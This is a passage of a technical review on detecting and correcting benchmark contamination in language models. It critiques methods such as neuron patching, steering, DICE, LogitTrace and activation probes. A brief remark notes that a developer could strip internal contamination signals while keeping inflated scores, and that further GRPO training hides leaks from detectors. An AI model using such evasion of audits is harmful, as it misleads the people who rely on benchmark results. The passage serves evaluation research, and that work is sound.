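Patching overshoots in two cases and falls short in four, so an auditor could not correct the error with a constant adjustment. It also damages general ability. On MMLU questions that had not leaked, patching lowered the contaminated Qwen2.5 model's score from 74.4% to 37.1%, while the clean counterpart scored 67.3%. Chai and colleagues report losses of 5.7 to 25.6 points on whichever of the two benchmarks had not leaked, much more than Zhu and colleagues found.

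The researchers who ran this test had a competing method of their own, which adds a small learned perturbation to the model's input vectors to bring its outputs closer to a reference model's. The method they tested lowered scores by only 0.9 to 4.1 points on the benchmark that had not leaked, but it left Qwen2.5 at 78.5% on the leaked MMLU questions, 11.5 points too high.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a clean model solves one question in 20% of attempts and another in 60%, and a patched model does the reverse. The averages match, although both questions are wrong by 40 points. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, therefore compare solve rates question by question:

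gap(q) = | P(patched model solves q) − P(clean model solves q) |

They estimate each probability from 50 attempts. They then group questions by how often the clean model solves them, average the gaps within each group, and average across the groups, so that the many questions the clean model never solves don't dominate the result. In a Llama-2 model contaminated with GSM8K, patching reduced the difference in average accuracy from 31.9 to 18.1 points, but reduced the per-question gap only from 32.6 to 24.8. Most of the remaining error was inflation that patching had not removed.

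The problem is worse for a method that doesn't use a base model. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) stop a model from using its most likely tokens at the start of an answer, blocking more of them when the model is more confident. On the same Llama-2 model, this brought average accuracy within 2.4 points of the clean model's, but the per-question gap was still 29.3.

If the base model has memorised a benchmark, restoring its activations also restores the contamination, whichever neurons are patched. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume clean base models and cannot guarantee this. The assumption is false for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500, so a patched score there may still include recalled answers. Before patching, an auditor should run the truncation test from Wu and colleagues on the base model. If the base model can complete the questions, a checkpoint from before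 the contamination would be a better source of activations.

A reference model may not have to be completely free of benchmark data. When Chai and colleagues contaminated theirs with up to 30% of the benchmark items, the results of their own method stayed largely stable. But they didn't repeat this test with neuron patching, and it doesn't cover a base model that has memorised most of a benchmark.

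### Steering without a base model

Steering can suppress memorised text without a second model, although the evidence comes from verbatim recall. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. While it answered, they added a vector to its activations at one layer:

a′ = a + αβv

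The vector v came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The number α is the feature's highest observed activation, and β sets the strength. One hundred experiments used random features at layers 9, 20 and 31, with strengths from −100 to 100.

Recall fell substantially at all three layers when the strength exceeded 50 in either direction, and no particular feature stood out. Suri and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently strong disturbance reduces recall, so a drop in recall alone doesn't show that an intervention targeted memory.

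Steering also affected other abilities. On a paraphrasing task, a score for similarity in meaning fell from 59.4 to 50.3 with steering at layer 31, and to 42.2 at layer 9. The text's perplexity, measured with GPT-2, rose to 1.9 times its normal value on average. On reasoning tasks, steering at layer 31 kept performance near normal, but strong steering at layer 9 reduced some scores almost to zero. Steering one feature related to San Francisco stopped the model from reciting a Harry Potter novel, but the model then began the book with a chilly morning in that city instead of answering the question.

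This is acceptable if the aim is to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, because any other text will do. Correcting a benchmark score is harder, because the model must still solve the problems it could solve without recall. Steering also provides no way to tell which strength produces the right score. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adds a gate that controls when to steer, much like Yan and colleagues' audit. The gate could protect unrelated answers, but it wouldn't set the right strength for contaminated ones.

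### When to prefer a fresh benchmark

Zhu and colleagues argue that patching takes far fewer resources than continually writing new benchmarks, which can also leak. Locating the neurons takes 78 hours on three A100 GPUs for each 7-billion-parameter architecture, and an auditor can then patch the same neurons in every model tuned from the same base.

But even a small fresh benchmark can be more accurate than a patched score. In the Llama-2 test by Hou and colleagues, the clean model's accuracy was about 22%, and the patched score was 18 points too high. A score on 100 new questions of the same difficulty would have a standard error of about 4 points. Adding more new questions would reduce that error, but testing the patched model on more leaked questions wouldn't remove its bias. If suitable new questions are available, they are the better way to measure what a model can do.

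A corrected score is more useful when a researcher needs a result on the old benchmark itself. For example, they may want to compare a new model with older ones that are no longer available and have only published GSM8K scores. New questions allow that comparison only if their difficulty closely matches GSM8K's. Patching is also useful for screening many models with a common base, because a drop in score like llamaRAGdrama's identifies a model that needs closer testing. In both cases the base model must be uncontaminated, and small differences between corrected scores mean little.

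Developers who control training have another option that doesn't require finding any neurons. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose planting some test questions in the training data at known rates. The developer uses them to calibrate an estimate m of the probability that the model has memorised a given question. A second estimate, c, is the probability that it would have answered correctly without contamination, based on how another language model does on the question. Each question then contributes

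m · c + (1 − m) · y

to the corrected score, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with m = 0.9 and c = 0.3 counts as 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37.

Wei and colleagues tested this correction on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, one trained with the test questions and one without. When a random 30% of an MMLU sample was heavily contaminated, the correction reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 1.8. When the leaked questions were mainly hard ones, the error fell only from 29.2 points to 15.4. With light contamination, the corrected score was slightly less accurate than the uncorrected one. The tests covered only exact copies, so the correction might not work for paraphrased questions.

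A developer could instead keep the planted questions out of training and use them as a fresh test. Calibrating m takes as few as 10 questions, far too few for a useful benchmark, while calibrating c takes several hundred. Correction is therefore the better use of a handful of unseen questions. An auditor who can't influence training could use a few hundred unseen questions to check shortcut neuron patching. If patching also lowers accuracy on those questions, the corrected score on the old benchmark is probably too low.

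## Building a detector from internal signals

A correction is useful once an auditor suspects that a benchmark is contaminated, but a detector has to work before then, on questions or models whose training data the auditor has never seen. It therefore needs a score, a threshold and known error rates. A location, such as layers 18 to 20, which Yan and colleagues identified, does not provide these.

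Detectors that use only a model's outputs are easier to run, but further training can defeat them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) contaminated models with a random half of each benchmark and tested whether ten detectors could tell the halves apart. Further GRPO training hid the contamination from the detectors. Internal activations might keep traces that the outputs no longer show.

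### What to test and what to compare it with

A detector can classify single questions or a whole benchmark. Classifying single questions is more useful because an auditor can drop the flagged ones, but when few questions are contaminated, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are contaminated, and a detector flags 96% of contaminated questions and 6% of clean ones. It will flag 48 contaminated questions and 57 clean ones.

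The overall flag rate is still informative. If p is the contaminated share of the benchmark, t the rate at which the detector flags contaminated questions and f the rate at which it flags clean ones, then on average

flag rate = p · t + (1 − p) · f

In the example, the flag rate is 10.5%, which gives p = (0.105 − 0.06) / (0.96 − 0.06) = 5%, the correct share. The estimate depends on t and f being the same on the new benchmark as on the questions used to measure them.

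Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, also tests sets of questions instead of single ones, but pooling questions doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), just over 60% of audit outcomes were correct. One of the methods needs a comparison set that the model hasn't seen, drawn from the same distribution as the suspect set, and auditors rarely have one.

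Another choice is whether to examine the fine-tuned model alone or compare it with its base model. A comparison removes much of what the two models share, such as their response to a question's difficulty. But it reveals only what tuning changed, so it misses answers that the base model had already memorised and tuning did not change.

The detector can also use one layer or all of them. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found a single activation in layer 10 that separated memorised tokens from others with 99% accuracy. The paper still trained probes, because the activation's size might be an artefact and did not necessarily reflect how strongly the model had memorised a token. *Neural Breadcrumbs* instead combines hidden states and attention patterns from across the network, and reports an average AUROC of 0.85. The two papers used different test data, so these figures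 don't show which approach is better.

### DICE and the most changed layer

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, proposed a method that first locates a layer and then trains a detector on it. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA2-7B on general instructions and another on instructions mixed with half of the GSM8K test set, 657 questions. DICE then works as follows:

1. Run both copies on a benchmark question and compare their states at its last token, layer by layer.
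2. Find the layer where the states are furthest apart, and repeat for every question.
3. Keep the layer that comes up most often.
4. Train a small neural network on that layer's states, with label 1 for states from the contaminated copy and 0 for states from the clean one.

The distance at layer ℓ for question x is

distance = ‖h_ℓ(x, contaminated) − h_ℓ(x, clean)‖

where h_ℓ is the model's state after that layer. It grew steadily with depth and then fell sharply near the top. In three settings, two with LLaMA2-7B and one with the smaller Phi-2, the method chose layers 29, 30 and 31 out of 33. Classifiers trained at the located layer did better than those trained at shallow layers or at the final ones.

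DICE selects a much later layer than those Yan and colleagues identify, which are about 70% of the way through their model. The two results needn't conflict, because DICE finds the layer where the copies differ most, which can be well after the layer where they began to differ. Residual-stream vectors also tend to get longer with depth. If the states have length 10 and differ by 1 at one layer, and have length 100 and differ by 5 at another, DICE selects the second, although the relative difference is 5% rather than 10%.

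The next table gives the AUROC for telling the contaminated copy from the clean one. Min-k% is an older detector based on the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens.

| Questions | DICE | Min-k% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked half of GSM8K | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Other half of GSM8K | 0.999 | 0.568 |
| Paraphrases of the leaked half | 0.999 | 0.147 |
| GSM-hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 1.000 | 0.798 |

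DICE flagged questions from the half of GSM8K that the contaminated copy had never trained on as reliably as those from the leaked half. Tu and colleagues count this as a success because they define contamination to include training on any data distributed like the benchmark. For an auditor who wants to know which questions leaked, these flags are false positives. In their heavier contamination setting, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 94.1% on the leaked half but only from 5.6% to 15.7% on the other, so the scores on the two halves need very different corrections.

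DICE may partly be distinguishing between two models rather than detecting contamination. Both copies answer the same questions, so any consistent difference between their internal states can produce a near-perfect AUROC. The classifier transferred to a third copy, trained on paraphrases of the leaked questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.994, but the clean model was the same in both tests. A stronger test would hold out several contaminated and several clean models, trained with different data and random seeds.

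DICE's scores depend on the type of question as well as the model. When Tu and colleagues tested the contaminated copy, its scores were all above 0.5 on GSM8K questions but mostly below 0.5 on questions from MATH, which they had not trained it on.

Across eleven models based on LLaMA2-7B, five of them from other organisations, DICE's average score also rose with benchmark accuracy (R² between 0.61 and 0.75). This also held for benchmarks unlike GSM8K. A contamination score should depend on how much a result is inflated rather than how high it is. A score that rises with accuracy could penalise a model for being good at mathematics.

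### LogitTrace and the path of the digits

LogitTrace classifies single questions in one model and uses every layer. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who originally called the method *MemLens*, began with the idea that a model settles on a memorised answer in its early layers. They found this too simple because several digits often stay active across the layers even for clean questions, so they trained a classifier on the whole path from the first layer to the last.

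The prompt contains the problem followed by "Answer:", so the model has to answer without writing a solution. At each layer, the logit lens converts the state at the answer position into token probabilities. LogitTrace keeps only the digits and rescales them to add up to 1:

p_ℓ(d) = probability of digit d / total probability of the digits 0 to 9

It adds the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, and the maximum:

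H_ℓ = −Σ p_ℓ(d) · log p_ℓ(d)

m_ℓ = largest p_ℓ(d)

Suppose layer 10 gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3. The entropy is 0.61 and the maximum probability is 0.7. If layer 11 gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33 and the maximum probability rises to 0.9.

Each layer has 12 channels for the ten digits, the entropy and the maximum, and another 12 for the change in each since the previous layer, so a 28-layer model yields 24 × 28 = 672 numbers per question. A small convolutional network with about 79,000 parameters slides filters over three neighbouring layers at a time, averages the results across the layers and classifies the question as contaminated or clean.

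Before this step, LogitTrace rescales each channel for each question to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the layers, which keeps the shape of the path but removes its size. A maximum that goes 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 over four layers becomes identical to one that goes 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14. That channel therefore shows where the model's confidence rises relative to other layers, but not whether it was ever high.

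For the Qwen models, He and colleagues drew contaminated questions from MATH-500 and AIME 1983–2024, keeping only those where the model's completion matched the reference answer. They drew clean questions from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath, although Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated. AUROC on the original text ranged from 0.905 to 0.982 across four models, but the contaminated and clean questions also differ in age and source.

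To see whether LogitTrace depends on exact wording, He and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the questions and translate them into French. The table shows the percentage of contaminated questions, then of clean ones, that LogitTrace flagged in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Detector | Original | Rephrased | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion matches the answer | 100.0 / 11.6 | 16.7 / 3.7 | 12.2 / 2.6 |
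| TS-Guessing (fills in a missing part) | 92.7 / 14.5 | 21.3 / 15.0 | 3.6 / 0.0 |
| Perplexity | 87.6 / 1.1 | 29.2 / 0.4 | 10.8 / 0.7 |
| Output distribution (similarity of repeated answers) | 64.7 / 28.0 | 62.6 / 45.3 | 26.4 / 16.5 |
| LogitTrace | 95.6 / 5.6 | 63.1 / 2.2 | 20.0 / 1.5 |

The completion method gets 100% on the original text because He and colleagues used the same criterion to choose the contaminated questions. LogitTrace's clearest advantage is on rephrased questions. The output-distribution method finds almost as many of them as LogitTrace does, but it also flags nearly half of the clean questions.

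LogitTrace performs much worse on translated questions in this model, although it flagged 46.4% of them in Llama3.1-8B, 64.2% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.1% in Qwen3-8B. A low rate may mean that the French wording doesn't trigger the memorised answer, rather than that the detector failed. Comparing accuracy on the flagged and unflagged translations with a clean model's accuracy would help to show whether LogitTrace is missing recall or the model isn't recalling the answers.

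The instructions for rephrasing and translating required every number and formula to stay the same, so a model could recognise a problem by its numbers. Versions of the problems with the same wording but new numbers would test the opposite case, which a good detector of memorised answers should usually not flag.

### What the detector needs from each depth

He and colleagues also trained detectors on only the lower layers. They measured F1, which combines the share of contaminated questions found with the share of flags that are correct.

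| Layers used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| First half | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| All | 95.2% | 88.9% |

They conclude that early layers already carry strong signs of memorisation. The result for the first third of the layers supports this only weakly, because flagging every question gives an F1 of 66.7% when half the questions are contaminated. The first half does better, and adding the second half raises F1 by 13 to 14 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second half includes layers 18 to 23, where Yan and colleagues see retrieval in the related mathematics model, but this ablation does not isolate those layers. Comparing a detector trained on those six layers alone with detectors trained on other groups of six would connect the two lines of work.

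A simple network that first averaged each channel over depth scored 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing, but this doesn't show that the order of events across layers is essential. The rescaling step had already set every channel's average to zero, so the network received 24 zeros for every question, apart from rounding errors, and would have failed however much information the original averages held. To test whether order matters, an experimenter could skip the rescaling for this network, or shuffle the layers in the same way for every question and retrain the convolutional network.

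### Questions injected on purpose

To test the detector's sensitivity, He et al. needed questions that the model had certainly seen, so they used LoRA to fine-tune Llama3.1-8B for 32 passes over questions from the clean set. They then ran the detector, which they had already trained. Higher LoRA ranks let the model store more.

| LoRA rank | Exact answers | Flagged as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
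| No fine-tuning | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 32 | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 128 | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The flag rate rises with the model's ability to reproduce the answers, as it should if the detector responds to memorisation. But sensitivity is low. At rank 512, the model reproduced 78.5% of the answers exactly, and LogitTrace flagged 45.1% of the questions. Even if every flag fell on a reproduced answer, the detector caught only 57% of them. On the original test, it flagged 95.7% of the questions labelled contaminated for the same model. Answers stored through LoRA may leave a different trace from answers stored in pretraining, or the original test may have been easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

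The experiment also needs a control group. He and colleagues take the rise in flags from about 2% to 40% as causal evidence that the detector captures memorisation, but they give no flag rate for similar questions left out of the fine-tuning. If that rate rose as much, the detector would be responding to fine-tuning in general. If it stayed at about 2%, their conclusion would be much stronger. Including a random half of the questions in the fine-tuning data and comparing flag rates between the halves would distinguish these cases.

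Real leaks may involve far fewer than 32 passes. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) trained models of up to 410 million parameters on GSM8K questions for three passes at rank 8. The output-distribution method performed at chance, while perplexity and Min-k% detected the contamination. LogitTrace flagged 14.9% of questions after 32 passes at the same rank, so it would probably find fewer after three. Running perplexity on LogitTrace's injected questions would show whether the paths through the layers reveal anything that this simpler score misses.

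### A flag rate without an answer key

He and colleagues applied the detector trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the mathematics questions in MMLU, and it flagged 94.9% of them. Nobody outside Alibaba knows which of these questions were in the training data, so the researchers could not count the correct flags and the false alarms. They therefore call the flagged questions "seen-like" instead of contaminated.

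The flag-rate formula suggests that the detector's error rates don't carry over to MMLU. For this model, LogitTrace flagged 89.4% of contaminated questions and 5.6% of clean ones in their original wording. With those rates, a flag rate of 94.9% gives

p = (0.949 − 0.056) / (0.894 − 0.056) = 1.07

or 107% of the questions contaminated. At least one of the two rates must be higher on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions differ from the competition problems used for training. If the false-alarm rate there were also close to 95%, the result would say nothing about contamination.

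The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. He and colleagues suggest that much of its success on MMLU mathematics may come from recall, but easy questions could produce the same gap, because a model may settle on their answers sooner whether or not it has seen them. Running the detector on new questions written in the style of MMLU would give a false-alarm rate for this benchmark.

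### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Some detectors look for what fine-tuning changed instead of judging each question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to a tuned model and to the model it was tuned from. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer states at each of the first five tokens:

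δⱼ = mean of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

They then identified the tokens that δⱼ makes more likely, and also added δⱼ to the tuned model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the tokens included words such as "Culinary" and the generated text resembled recipes, even though the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

To measure how informative such traces are, they asked an AI agent to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. With the traces and five queries to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the traces, it identified it for 39%, even with 50 queries.

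This would be of limited use for finding a leaked benchmark, since Minder and colleagues note in a discussion of an earlier version that the trace is mostly independent of context. It could show that a model was trained on mathematics, but not which questions were in the training data, and training on legitimate problems would probably leave a similar trace. Mixing unrelated text into the tuning data also removed most of the signal, and the agent no longer did well when there was as much unrelated text as original tuning data. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. In Tu and colleagues' lighter contamination setting, the 657 leaked questions made up under 3% of the tuning data.

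Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, looks for small fractions of bad training data, but "contamination" there means harmful examples, such as dangerous medical advice, and not leaked test questions. The method runs a base model and its tuned version on 10 to 30 prompts and takes the difference Δh between their states at each prompt's last token, usually at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model breaks this difference into features, and the method removes those that mostly reflect writing style. The score is the squared length of what remains:

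S(x) = ‖filtered Δh(x)‖²

An auditor compares these scores with those of a reference model tuned on harmless data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, AUROC was 1.000 when 1% of the training examples were harmful, whereas a method based on generated text first detected harm at 7.5%. The choice of layer made little difference. Of the nine layers tested, all from layer 4 onward gave 1.000, and the earliest gave about 0.95. AUROC was lower for SmolLM2-1.7B (about 0.82 with 5% harmful data) and for rank-4 LoRA (0.82 to 0.86).

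The detector's score doesn't seem to measure the amount of contamination. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful examples and 3.67 with 20%. These results contradict Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable fraction, which assumes the gap grows in proportion to the fraction of harmful examples. An auditor who needs to know how much a benchmark score is inflated would have to calibrate the detector's score in some other way.

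CANARY also gave an AUROC of about 0.5 for models tuned on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens. A detector of harmful data should not flag such models, but correct solutions to leaked mathematics problems are also harmless, so the published method might well miss them.

CANARY's use of a matched reference model could carry over to detecting leaked benchmark questions. An auditor would tune a copy of the base model on similar mathematics problems without the leaked questions, then compare how far each tuned model had moved from the base on benchmark questions and on new ones. If only the suspect model had moved further on the benchmark questions, that would point to a leak, since general mathematics practice should affect both models. The auditor should also run a comparison that uses only the models' outputs, because on the related task of picking out harmful prompts, the divergence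 between the two models' token probabilities matched CANARY's AUROC of 0.96.

All these comparisons need a base model that has not seen the benchmark, which is harder to assume with recent releases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models keep writing after they had answered a test question, and counted the other test questions that appeared word for word with their reference answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. An auditor can run this test on a base model before using it for comparison, but a low count doesn't prove the model is clean, because the test misses paraphrases and any answer the model remembers without the full question.

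## Testing whether the detector sees contamination or something else

A classifier trained to separate two sets of questions will use any difference between them that helps. If the contaminated questions are also older, easier or about different topics, a high AUROC may come from those differences rather than from contamination. The detector may then flag questions that the model has never seen. A detector that reads activations has the same problem, because activations also reflect a question's topic and difficulty.

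### Labels that follow the benchmark

For LogitTrace, He and colleagues took contaminated questions from one group of benchmarks, including MATH-500, and clean ones from another, including AIME 2025 and the disputed MinervaMath. No benchmark supplied both kinds, so anyone who recognised a question's source could label it correctly without running the model.

The contaminated labels also depend on the completion test that scores 100% as a baseline. The same test flags 8.7% to 14.4% of the clean questions, depending on the model. So a question that the model completes exactly counts as contaminated if it comes from MATH-500 and as clean if it comes from AIME 2025. The contaminated set also leaves out questions that were in the training data but that the model can't complete exactly, and these are probably the hardest to detect.

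LogitTrace reads digit probabilities at the position where the answer is due, so differences between the answers could also help it identify the contaminated set. If answers in that set start with certain digits more often, the digit channels could pick that up.

Rephrasing the questions doesn't remove these differences, because the topic, difficulty and answer stay the same. In Qwen3-8B, LogitTrace's AUROC rose from 0.905 on the original wording to 0.960 on the rephrased questions. A detector that relied on memorised wording should have got worse. The rise may be due to chance, but it would be expected if the detector relies partly on topic or difficulty.

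The LoRA experiment avoids the problem because it used the same questions before and after training, so the rise in flags from 2.2% to 45.1% can't come from a difference between benchmarks. For the main results, He and colleagues could train a second classifier on the text of the questions alone. If that classifier also reached an AUROC above 0.9, the layers would have added little.

### Sets that differ only in exposure

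Braun makes this kind of check a condition for running an audit. The suspect and reference sets must be exchangeable, meaning that someone who saw only a question's text could do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from.

Only random assignment guarantees this. A developer puts a random half of a pool of questions in the training data and withholds the rest. Failing that, someone can write new questions to match the old ones. GSM1k does this for GSM8K, with 1,000 arithmetic problems of similar length, answer size and difficulty for people. An auditor can also compare a corpus's training text with the validation text that its developers held back. Sets from different dates or sources do not qualify, which rules out LogitTrace's main test and most audits of existing benchmarks, since few benchmarks have a matched set. Braun suggests that developers reserve a random part of each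 new benchmark for later audits.

To check whether two sets are exchangeable, Braun trains a text-only classifier. Its inputs are average token embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the text's probability under a separate language model, but nothing that the audited model's layers compute. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

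| Sets compared | How they differ | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia text from before and after a model's training cutoff | 0.855–0.856 |
| The Pile, a public training corpus | Training text and held-back validation text | 0.490–0.521 |
| PIQA, questions about everyday physical tasks | Randomly injected and withheld questions | 0.508–0.515 |

WikiMIA is widely used to test detectors of training data, but a classifier that never runs the model can solve most of it. A high score on WikiMIA is therefore not evidence that a detector has found memorisation.

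This matters for an early activation probe from *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). They collected texts that a model had not seen, fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half, and trained a linear probe on the copy's activations to distinguish the two halves. They then applied the probe to the original model. On WikiMIA, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.655 for the best existing method.

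The probe's training labels were random, so training should not have taught it to detect dates. Its output could still vary with an article's date in the test. A model's training data usually includes a great deal about events before its cutoff, so an article about one of them may produce activations like those of a memorised text even if that article was not in the data.

Liu and colleagues also tested the probe on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated during pretraining. In this test, the two sets came from the same benchmark. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.540 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that the model had seen once, and to 0.519 on CommonsenseQA, which it had seen twice. Six methods based on the model's outputs scored between 0.461 and 0.530, so neither kind of method did much better than guessing at one or two exposures.

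### A probe with more controls

Braun's own method first restricts the probe to states at tokens before the answer. A contaminated model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and a state taken after the answer can reveal this. The probe would then detect the inflated score, which the auditor already knows about, without helping to explain it. Such a state could also separate an easy set from a hard one when neither is contaminated. LogitTrace meets the restriction because it reads the position just before the answer, but it tracks the answer as it forms there, so it may still detect difficulty.

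Subtracting the text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can falsely indicate contamination. Braun tried this in simulations without contamination, using a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 3% when the text-only classifier had 96 features and 98.8% when it had 1,200, because the extra features made that classifier less accurate and so increased the difference.

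Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. The embeddings at layer 0 contain only information about the text, while a memory signal would have to appear in later layers. The statistic is

T = Σ w_ℓ · (A_ℓ − B_ℓ)

where A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, B_ℓ is a baseline accuracy, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero. Because of the zero sum, adding the same amount to the accuracy at every layer doesn't change T.

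The baseline comes from a placebo split. Braun makes the reference set twice as large as the suspect set, uses half of it for the main comparison, and divides the other half into two groups that differ in some surface feature. The model has seen neither group, so a probe that separates them can only be using the text. Braun picks the split whose layer-0 accuracy is closest to that of the real comparison.

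In an invented example with three layers, the weights are −1, 0 and +1. The probe's accuracies are 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58, so their weighted sum is 0.58 − 0.52 = 0.06. The placebo accuracies are 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, so their weighted sum is 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04. T is the difference, 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The other 0.04 comes from surface differences that become easier to read in later layers.

This correction can be large. On WikiMIA, the placebo accuracy varied by 12.6 points across the layers of one Pythia model and by 29.1 points across those of another. On the Pile, it varied by less than 4 points. In simulations where text differences became more readable in deeper layers, leaving out the placebo raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 71.7%.

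The last step is a permutation test. Braun shuffles the suspect and reference labels many times, refits the probe each time and recalculates the contrast. The p-value is the share of all contrasts, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. For example, if two of 399 shuffles match or exceed the original contrast, p is 3/400, or 0.0075.

### A positive result that disappeared

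Braun applied the method to the Pile and to PIQA. On the Pile, none of four audits found a signal, as expected for text the models had seen about once. The PIQA test used 1.4-billion-parameter models whose developers had randomly chosen some test questions and inserted them into the training data 7 or 50 times. Braun ran the probe on either the full record, typically 44 words, or only the question, typically 7 words.

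| Times inserted | Text read | p, placebo baseline treated as exact | p, baseline variance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One of the four tests at first looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it came from the model exposed to 7 copies, and 50 copies should leave a stronger signal. For the same questions, the shorter text gave a result in the opposite direction.

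The problem was the placebo baseline, which depends on a random split but which the permutation test had treated as exact. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. For the apparent detection the ratio was 1.31, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65, times the original. This reduces the result from about 2.4 standard deviations above zero to about 1.5, and p rises to 0.0745.

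Despite this null result, the models may still contain a signal of having seen the questions. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, or that appears only at other token positions. The statistic is also more sensitive to a signal that grows with depth. In the three-layer example, accuracies of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.52 would give a contrast of zero, even though the middle layer separates the sets better than the other two.

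The method may also not be sensitive enough. In simulations with 200 suspect questions, it detected a difference of one to two accuracy points between layer 0 and the best layer about 80% of the time. Including the baseline's variance makes the null distribution 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide, so a signal would have to be larger by about the same factor to be detected as often. These results cover only one benchmark and one model size, but they show that a carefully controlled probe can miss questions that a model has seen 50 times.

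### What later training does to the evidence

A detector that works right after contamination may fail once the developer trains the model further. For its GRPO experiment, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data plus a random half of each of six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. It then ran GRPO on clean questions only.

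| Detector | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model | 0.891 | 0.801 |
| Loss, the average surprise per token | 0.755 | 0.613 |
| Min-k% | 0.750 | 0.613 |

The inflated scores largely remained after GRPO. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the leaked questions. Its lead was 5.1 points, down from 8.8 before GRPO.

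The researchers trace the loss of evidence to GRPO's clipping rule, which ignores updates that would change a token's probability too much. They argue that clipping affects unseen questions more, because the model's correct solutions to them include more unlikely ones. Ignoring some of these unlikely solutions makes the model more confident in its usual ones, until they resemble its solutions to leaked questions. When the researchers removed clipping from GRPO, the loss detector's AUROC fell by 2 points instead of 14. Four more epochs of supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination either, so further training alone does not explain the loss of evidence.

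In a second experiment, the researchers trained finished reasoning models on leaked questions. The average score of one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most detectors performed close to chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident on the withheld halves of the benchmarks. If training on one random half of a benchmark changes how a model treats the other, comparing the two halves within that model can miss the contamination. An auditor would also need a clean version of the model for comparison.

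All ten detectors in the study used the models' outputs, so it is still unknown whether internal signals survive GRPO better. This gap matters for models like Yan and colleagues' Qwen, whose scores rose during GRPO. A developer who wanted to hide contamination could also remove an internal signal while keeping most of the inflated score.

### Whether looking inside beats simpler tests

An auditor who can read a model's activations can also compute its token probabilities, so an internal detector is worth the effort only if it outperforms detectors that use those probabilities. *No Memorization, No Detection* tested perplexity, Min-k% and the output-distribution method CDD on Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on data with known test questions inserted 1, 5 or 10 times. CDD counts how many of 50 sampled answers nearly match the model's most likely answer.

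For the largest model, CDD was more than 55% accurate in 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k%. With rank-256 LoRA on GSM8K, perplexity was 75% accurate after one insertion and 100% after five. CDD was 50% accurate after one insertion, 59% after five and 92% after ten. CDD works only when training has made the model repeat nearly the same answer each time.

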